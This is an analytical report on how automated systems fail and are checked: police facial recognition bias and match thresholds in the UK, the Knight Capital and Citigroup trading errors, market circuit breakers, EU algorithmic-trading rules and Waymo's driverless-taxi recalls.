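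The most widely quoted rates are from the 0.80 setting, where the rate for Black volunteers was more than 100 times the rate for white volunteers. That ratio is very uncertain because the white rate seems to come from a single volunteer, but the difference between the two rates is statistically significant. At 0.70 the ratio is only about four to one, but the gap is 39 percentage points, up from 5 at 0.80, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to how much harm a setting does.

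A false match puts at risk someone whose picture is in the database, usually a person of the same sex and ethnicity as the one police are looking for. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate at a match threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women made up 1 per cent of the arrests but would be 9 per cent of the wrong candidates. White men made up 69 per cent of the arrests and would be 29 per cent of the wrong candidates. The estimate assumes a database with equal numbers of each group, which the real one does not have, so the true shares will differ.

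The laboratory chose 0.80 because it showed the differences clearly, not because police were known to use it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to tell them which setting police use. But the Home Office says that at the police setting the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at settings of about 0.80 or below, so police are probably using a setting at which the groups fare very differently.

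### A stricter setting, for a few weeks

Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. Police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the council then ordered a higher threshold.

According to council documents, the stricter setting greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that returned any candidate from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the police inspectorate found the council had both announced and relaxed the stricter setting in November 2024.

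Police made about 21,000 searches a month in 2024, so the stricter setting would have left nearly 9,000 of them without candidates. The harm to investigations depends on how many of the removed candidates were the right person. Moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 per cent of the true matches in the laboratory, but this is weak evidence that most of the removed candidates were false, because the volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed. Pictures from security cameras tend to score lower, so a strict threshold would remove more true matches in real investigations. The inspectorate found that both false and successful matches fell.

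Police could have investigated this by following up a few hundred of the searches that no longer returned anyone. Instead, the forces that had lost leads complained, while innocent people in the database had no comparable way to object. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias over a year after the police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had found out only the previous week.

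### Waiting for the replacement

Nothing had replaced the old software by November 2026. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, and had planned to test it in operation early in 2026. It now says in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces can start using the algorithm in 2027.

The new algorithm appears to be much better. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), it made no errors of either kind across a range of thresholds. It was also fairer at looser settings, where it did make mistakes. At a setting where 2 per cent of all searches returned a wrong person, the rate was 2.4 per cent for Black volunteers and 1.5 per cent for white ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

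However, a system that makes no false matches against 180,000 pictures may still make some against 19 million. Finding none in 3,914 searches is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.08 per cent of searches. A database about 100 times larger gives about 100 times as many chances of a false match, which would raise the rate to roughly 8 per cent. The real rate is probably much lower if police set the threshold well above the highest score given to a false match in the test, but they should still check it on the full database with ordinary security-camera images.

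Upgrading the software might have been quicker. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, and that the company says later versions have much less bias. The laboratory tested only version 5.5, so its results don't confirm the company's claim.

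### What police gain

The figures most favourable to the police come from live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. The alerts led to 962 arrests. The Home Office says fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap.

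The Home Office adds that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year. This is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because the announcement doesn't compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras.

Results also depend on who walks past the cameras. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that cost £320,000. The trial was a poor use of money because the technology led directly to no arrests, but it produced only one false match. That rate is about as low as the Metropolitan Police's, at a few false alerts per million faces.

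Live facial recognition has harmed people too. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, says police detained him for half an hour after a false match. But live searches use a watchlist far smaller than the national database, and officers can check the person's identity on the spot. The record of live searches is therefore weak evidence about searches of 19 million photographs after a crime.

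The benefits of those searches are less clear. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls them a valuable tool that can identify suspects in seconds and reduces the need to publish people's pictures in the media. They can also identify missing and dead people. But Biometric Update reports that forces could not clearly show that the searches had improved their performance. There is no error rate for the older methods, such as asking officers or the public whether they recognise a face, though these can also lead to the wrong person.

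### How accurate software leads to wrongful arrests

The best facial recognition algorithms now make few errors in laboratory tests. The Conversation reported in February 2026 that the top 16 in the leading international tests, run by the US standards institute NIST, each missed fewer than 1 per cent of true matches when the false-positive rate was held at 0.3 per cent. At that rate, if police made 25,000 searches a month for people who were not in the database, 75 of those searches would still return a wrong candidate.

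A claim that software is "99 per cent accurate" usually describes searches for people who are in the database. If the culprit is not in the database because they have never been arrested, the software should return no matches. At a threshold of 0.70, Cognitec's software found 99.8 per cent of the people who were in the database, but it also returned a wrong person in a third of the searches for people who were not. The share of correct leads therefore depends on how often the culprit is in the database.

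Police rely on people to catch the remaining errors. The Home Office requires a trained operator and an investigator to examine each potential match and then look for other evidence. A close lookalike can fool both people because they compare the same two pictures, and automation bias may make them less critical, so their checks are not fully independent. Other evidence, such as a phone record or a work rota, is much better protection because it doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like.

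The inspectorate found that investigators did not always look for it. A match is not legal evidence of identity, but in a Home Office survey of 779 people who use the database, about a third got this wrong or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on facial recognition in the past year.

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the council documents, but this offers little reassurance because many forces keep poor records. The anti-surveillance group Big Brother Watch points to Alvi Choudhury, whom police wrongly arrested and held for nine hours, and to a roofer who ended up in court. The inspectorate could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

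Police forces are supposed to audit 1 per cent of their facial recognition searches. Only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had audited at least that share, judging by figures in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Seven had not appointed an auditor, and two had auditors who could not access the database.

The government announced in November 2026 that it would require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog able to seek court orders against police forces that break the rules. The inspectorate also wants forces to collect data on the results of their searches by the end of 2027. If they record whether each candidate turns out to be the right person, police chiefs will be able to estimate how many correct matches a stricter threshold would lose.

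## Automated trading and market circuit breakers

Trading firms use software to decide the timing, price and size of the orders they send to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, a fault in one such program cost Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program followed fixed rules, as did the Citigroup systems that sold $1.4 billion of shares in 2022 because of a typing error.

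Firms and exchanges use several layers of limits and halts to contain faults like these. Some act on a single firm's orders, while others stop trading in one company's shares or in the whole market.

### Old code on one server

Knight's fault began nine years earlier, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The fault was in a router, a program that splits a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges.

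1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had traded enough shares. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
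4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check.
5. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it had no working counter.

Knight could have caught the mistake before trading opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

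Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order, but they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Technicians searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the exchanges. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This caused those servers to begin failing in the same way, because they also still had Power Peg on them.

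In total, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades, an average of about 19,000 per order. By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost the $460 million on these positions. Eleven months later its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

### What each layer would have done at Knight

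The safeguard closest to the fault is a check on each order as it leaves the firm. Knight checked orders going into the router but did not compare them with the orders that came out. A rule preventing child orders from adding up to more shares than their parent order would have stopped the faulty server almost immediately. The router had a price limit of 9.5 per cent from the best quote, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212. It would also have let through any number of orders at ordinary prices.

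A capital limit caps the total a firm can have at risk. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not linked it to anything that could block an order. Its positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would probably have stopped the router within seconds, even if nobody understood the fault. Knight's technicians were still trying to understand it 45 minutes later. Instead of an automatic limit, Knight relied on staff watching a screen that showed positions but not the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

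If Knight's positions grew at a steady pace, disconnecting the router from the market with a kill switch after five minutes would have limited them to a ninth of their final size. One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies set to shut down automatically when losses passed a limit, but the technicians working on the router had no guidance on when to disconnect it.

With a fault this fast, Knight should have disconnected its trading system before diagnosing the problem. A kill switch does not reverse trades, and it can leave a firm with half of a hedge, exposed to the price moves it was trying to avoid. But Knight's customers could have gone to another broker for the morning, whereas a family whose benefit stops cannot get it elsewhere.

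Exchanges run the next layer of safeguards, price bands on individual stocks. Under the US system, Limit Up/Limit Down, a stock cannot trade outside a band around its recent average price, typically 5 per cent either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading pauses for five minutes. The exchanges introduced the system in 2013, after Knight's failure. Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent in 75 of the 154 stocks, so bands might have paused trading in up to half of the 154. They would have paused fewer if prices moved gradually, because the band moves with the average. The router would have kept trading the other stocks and resumed trading the paused ones when they reopened.

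The last layer is a market-wide halt, which stops all US share trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough in a day. Knight's fault would almost certainly not have triggered one, because the router bought about as much as it sold and traded only 154 stocks. The outer layers protect other investors from extreme prices, but do little for a firm whose software is losing money at normal prices.

US regulators had required the inner layers since 2011, under a rule that obliges brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed their capital limits. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the company obeyed the rule after listing its existing controls and confirming that each one worked, but they had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices. It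 fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account.

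The trader did check the basket's value, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the value field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 visible at a time. Some were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override. The rest were *soft blocks*, and the trader overrode all of them with one click, without scrolling down. A final screen showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

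| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Still running when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

Citigroup sold only 0.3 per cent of the mistaken basket, but that was still 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. The limits were only part of the reason so little was sold. The trading algorithm was designed to spread its orders over the day to get a good average price, so it had offered only a small part of the basket to the market by the time the trader cancelled. The rejection of $7 billion of orders was mostly luck, because the system rejected them for reasons other than their size.

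The people assigned to monitor trading did not catch the error. The usual team was on scheduled leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. They were busy phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. That team emailed the replacements 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders and followed up four hours later.

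The trader found the error at 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, on a risk screen that showed a large and growing bet against European shares. The trader tried several times to cancel and succeeded at 9:10:30. At the average pace of about $100 million a minute, that delay added roughly $350 million of sales. If the trader had not looked at that screen, the 42 remaining orders could have gone on selling for hours.

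A European share index fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the bank did not extend it to London until eleven days after the error, when it set a limit of $4 billion. That limit would stop a $444 billion mistake but would allow a basket almost 70 times the size the trader wanted, so Citigroup still depends on its other controls to catch smaller errors.

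One of those other controls suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. Citigroup had loosened the trigger from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and had not reviewed the change since. An expiry date on the change would have forced a review.

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. BaFin, the German regulator, fined the bank's Frankfurt unit €12.975 million. According to Banking Dive, that unit had outsourced its monitoring to London but remained responsible for it. Citigroup told the publication that the episode "arose from an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". This is true, but the PRA had been criticising the bank's trading controls since 2018. In May 2018 the bank lost $2.7 million after an exchange rejected both halves of a matched purchase and sale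 for being too large, and staff resubmitted only part of the purchase in time. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them.

### Do market-wide halts calm a falling market?

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988. Under the present rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, near the end of the trading day. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the day.

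The only such halt before 2020 was in October 1997, under an earlier version of the rules. Four more followed within ten days in 2020 as COVID-19 spread, all at the 7 per cent level, and there appear to have been none since. The times and closing levels below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| March 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
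|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | down 5.2% |

A halt is supposed to give investors time to think and buyers time to arrive, so a better test than whether prices recover is whether trading is more orderly afterwards. The Working Group found that prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed, and that every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. It concluded that the halts had worked as intended. On three of the four days the market closed lower than it had been when the halt began, but a lower price may be the right one when the news is bad.

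This evidence is encouraging but limited. Exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body wrote the report, with advisers from large trading firms, so they were judging their own rules. They also had no similar day without a halt for comparison, and early trading after bad overnight news might have settled down anyway.

Critics argue that a halt can speed up the fall it is supposed to interrupt. Suppose the index is down 6 per cent and an investor needs to sell today. If trading stops at 7 per cent, the investor may be unable to sell for 15 minutes and then face a lower price, so selling now is safer. When many investors reason this way, their sales push the index to the trigger. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

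The 1997 halt in the US is consistent with the idea that triggers can cause selling. Trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow Jones index fell 4.5 per cent, and when it resumed, prices fell rapidly to the next trigger, at about 7 per cent. China fared worse in January 2016 with triggers at 5 and 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities suspended the rule. Neither case proves that the triggers caused the selling, but both suggest that triggers should be far apart and well beyond the falls of an ordinary bad day. The Working Group rejected lowering the first US trigger to 5 per cent, partly because of earlier experience with low triggers.

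A study by the WFE, the exchanges' international trade group, found little sign of a magnet effect in March 2020. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and prices stabilised afterwards. According to Investment Executive, the study also found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the halts, which made trading more expensive for a while. The finding on the magnet effect should carry limited weight, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March, traders had about one second to react to the approaching trigger. The 18 March halt was the only one that left much time for the effect to develop, because prices slid for two hours before it.

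Single-stock pauses were far more common than market-wide halts. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that over 28 per cent of stocks on the two main US exchanges had at least one pause in March 2020, compared with 1.4 per cent in January. After the market-wide halts, rapid price rises triggered most of these pauses, which suggests that some selling had pushed prices too low.

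A halt also has to reach every connected market. The Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures stopped them manually about a minute after each trigger, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps. Staff could react that quickly because the New York Stock Exchange had opened a conference call with the other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7 per cent. The industry rehearses the halts four times a year. The SEC made the rules permanent in March 2022 in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval*.

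### What European rules require of trading firms

EU law counts trading as algorithmic when a computer automatically determines details of an order such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Software that only chooses which exchange receives an order does not count, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains. The detailed duties are in a regulation called RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. The main ones are:

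- **Limits before trading.** Firms must cap the price, value and volume of orders. They must also count how often a strategy repeats itself, and disable it after a set number of repetitions until a designated person turns it back on. A limit of this kind on Knight's router would have stopped Power Peg.
- **A kill function.** A firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately, on every exchange it uses.
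- **Testing.** Firms must test an algorithm before using it and after any material change. They must check that it works with the exchange's systems and can cope with stressed markets.
- **Annual self-assessment.** Each year a firm must review its systems and controls against the rules and validate the result.
- **A continuity plan.** The plan must cover when to use the kill function, how to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and how to manage the orders and positions left behind.

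The last duty is unusually close to a full contingency plan because it covers what happens after the shutdown. Knight would have needed such a plan for its $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

Self-assessment is the weakest of these safeguards on its own. Knight's staff did a similar assessment under the American rule and overlooked the router. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined ten firms that trade with their own money, found that self-assessments had improved since 2018 but that some skipped parts of RTS 6. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade limits, and they generally introduced new algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades.

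Testing was less consistent. Some firms simulated only a narrow range of market conditions, and those that bought algorithms from outside relied on the supplier's tests. At some firms, compliance staff did not understand the technology well enough to challenge the traders. At others, it was unclear who was responsible for the limits, which matters when someone has to decide whether to loosen one, as Citigroup did in 2020. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two of the firms to attest formally to their progress.

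The FCA based its review on the firms' documents, data it requested and meetings. It did not publish how many firms had each weakness or how often their algorithms had failed, and its published findings do not mention kill functions. Orders can be difficult to cancel, as when Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel a single basket. A regulator could test kill functions directly by timing how long a firm takes to cancel every order in a simulated market.

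### Learned trading models

The FCA's 2025 review does not treat machine-learning models separately, beyond urging firms to keep their testing up to date with technology. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, went further in a February 2026 briefing for national supervisors, saying that it covered AI because of its growing use in algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). According to the law firm Linklaters, the briefing also includes lessons from a joint review of firms' order limits after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets.

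ESMA mainly applies the existing rules to learned models. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* reports that supervisors should check how firms deal with AI in their annual self-assessments. Firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the systems work. The briefing is not binding, and national authorities can depart from it without explaining why, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

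According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, a firm must retest an algorithm after a material change, which ESMA defines broadly as one that may alter how the algorithm behaves. ESMA warns that a model that retrains on new data changes a little each time, and that these small changes can add up without ever prompting a test.

Suppose a firm retests its model only when an update raises the average order size by more than 5 per cent. If each night's retraining raises it by 2 per cent, no update triggers a retest, but after 20 nights the average order is 49 per cent larger (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). The firm could avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested, instead of with the previous night's. The third update would then trigger a retest.

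Limits on orders and capital need no such adjustment, because they apply to what the software sends to the market, regardless of how it made the decision. They can be harder to set for a learned model, though, since its normal behaviour may change as it retrains. If a firm raises its limits each time the model starts trading in larger amounts, they will restrain the model less.

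## Waymo's driverless taxis

Knight Capital could have limited its losses by disconnecting its router from the market. A driverless taxi is harder to switch off safely, because a stopped car is still in the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American driverless taxi business. It offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

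Waymo's cars appear to injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But they have passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes, and they kept doing both after Waymo updated the software to prevent it.

### Limits, stops and remote advice

Waymo's software uses machine-learning models to recognise objects around the car and predict how they will move. The company also sets written limits, which it calls the approved scope of operation, on where and when the cars may drive. These limits can be narrower than the law allows. California approved speeds of up to 65 mph in 2024, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. But Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo did not offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025.

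If the software cannot find a safe way to proceed, it stops the car. Ideally the car pulls over first, but on a narrow or crowded street it may stop in its lane.

A Waymo taxi can send a question to remote staff, who look at pictures from its cameras and might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way round an obstacle. The staff do not steer, and the software stays in control, so a lost connection doesn't leave a moving car without a driver. However, a car waiting for an answer may stand still until one arrives.

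Reports in March 2026 put the number of these staff at about 70. Waymo had 3,791 driverless cars that April, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. That is about 54 cars per staff member.

### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stalled at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm what the car has detected. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind.

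This can happen even to a team that normally has plenty of time, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 70 staff are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 600 cars each need help once an hour, ten requests arrive per minute and the staff are busy 7 per cent of the time. If a power cut makes all 600 cars ask for help in the same minute, the last car waits more than four minutes, and it may have to ask again at the next junction where the lights are out.

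Human drivers would have reacted to the dead lights in many different ways. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse the others.

At San Francisco's 2 March 2026 hearing on the outage, emergency officials objected that police officers and firefighters were having to move stalled cars. These workers are busiest during a power cut, and stopping to clear a robotaxi from a junction delays their response to emergencies. Baron describes officials' earlier anger at Waymo cars that repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in the city's first years of paid rides.

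California has since tightened its rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic order telling a company to get its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such an order would help at a fire on an ordinary day but would do less in a power cut, because cars waiting for remote advice can't drive away. To get them moving, companies would need to have planned for a surge in requests.

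The danger of stopping also depends on the road. A car stopped on a quiet street is a nuisance, but one stopped in a freeway lane may cause a high-speed crash.

Waymo could reduce these stoppages by letting its cars proceed when they are less certain, but they might then also proceed when they should wait. In all five recalls that Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026, the cars had kept going or set off too soon.

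### Five recalls in a year

A vehicle maker that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and repair every affected vehicle. Waymo owns its cars, so it can repair them by sending new software or tighter operating limits. Waymo writes its own recall reports, including the descriptions of the defects.

| Filed | Vehicles | Defect | Temporary limits | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Car sets off again while a school bus is still loading or unloading | – | Installed 5–17 November 2025 |
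| May 2026 | 3,791 | Car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Weather and map restrictions | Not ready when Waymo filed |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Car may drive at speed into a freeway construction zone | Freeway restrictions | Installed 16–29 June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | No freeway driving | Not ready by late November |
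| November 2026 | 4,488 | Car may not stay stopped for police hand signals | – | Completed 6 November |

Waymo finished two of the repairs weeks before it filed the recall, so in those cases the recall was mainly a public record of the repair. The record is useful, but it doesn't show that the repair worked.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 a Waymo car came out of a side street and passed in front of such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation after reading about it in the press.

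The school district in Austin, Texas, then listed 19 violations, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one, a car drove past a school bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. At least five happened after Waymo told the district that it had fixed the software. Waymo still maintained that the update made its cars better than human drivers at this task.

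The cars had often recognised the school bus. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off before the bus had turned off its lights or folded its stop arm. Waymo also mentions features designed to keep its cars from delaying priority vehicles. This suggests that part of the difficulty was balancing reasons to stop against reasons to keep moving, which a better camera would not have solved.

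The violations continued in 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, is examining one from January. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the 2025 update had failed. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

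The fault has therefore lasted more than a year, and much of the public evidence came from journalists and a school district. Nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. Human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally. A district with cameras on its buses could count violations by human drivers and Waymo's cars and, with mileage data from Waymo, compare them fairly.

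### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. As with the buses, the software recognised the hazard but responded badly. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove on.

The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This was a sensible fallback because Waymo could apply it to every car before anyone had worked out how the software should judge the depth of water, though it meant turning down some rides in bad weather.

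But the limits depend on predicting where water will collect. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April restrictions were apparently too narrow. NHTSA also told Waymo that its recall report lacked the legally required description of a remedy, and asked for an amended report.

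### Into the construction zones

The freeway problem began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to such closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered active construction zones in a different way, by driving between the cones that marked off a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

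That month, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone while police chased it. He recalled thinking, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo." The company gave him three free rides, each worth up to $40, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. But its cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). No one was hurt in these eleven incidents.

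Three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The DMV dates this to 5 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that they entered on separate occasions. If so, Waymo missed a chance to reroute the later cars after the first had entered.

The next day a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding back traffic so that crews can clear the road ahead, Mack Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

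In May, Waymo had restricted its freeway driving within a day. This time the DMV acted first. On 11 November it banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

### Why the June repair did not hold

According to Reuters, Waymo has attributed the latest incidents to unusual circumstances. The company was still working on a remedy in late November. But its description of the June repair shows several weaknesses.

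The update was supposed to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. The second and third changes don't help if the car fails to recognise the zone.

Waymo also improved how its cars handle planned closures and made more remote help available to cars that entered a zone. Advance information does not help if police or a road crew close a lane at short notice, and remote help begins only after the car is already among the workers.

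As Waymo described it, the update did not cover the traffic break. It improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", but the police on Interstate 280 were on an open freeway.

Incidents can continue even after Waymo's cars get better at recognizing freeway closures, because a large fleet encounters so many of them. Suppose that the cars pass 1,000 closures a day and that an update cuts the share they miss from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. A car will then enter a closed lane once every five days on average instead of once a day, which is still eight times in 40 days.

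Waymo's cars had 11 recorded incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The rate per mile may still have fallen, since Waymo had expanded its freeway service and had restricted it for part of the spring, but that can't be determined without figures for freeway miles or closures. Potter quotes Waymo calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but that is hard to reconcile with 11 in less than six weeks.

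Waymo probably also returned its cars to freeways too soon. They began going back nine days after the first of them received the update, and Waymo's report to NHTSA includes no test results that would justify this.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

The best argument for Waymo is that its cars seem to hurt fewer people. The company claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause any injury. In late 2025 it claimed reductions of 91 and 80 per cent, and 92 per cent for crashes that injure pedestrians. These percentages come from:

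Reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per million miles ÷ human drivers' crashes per million miles)

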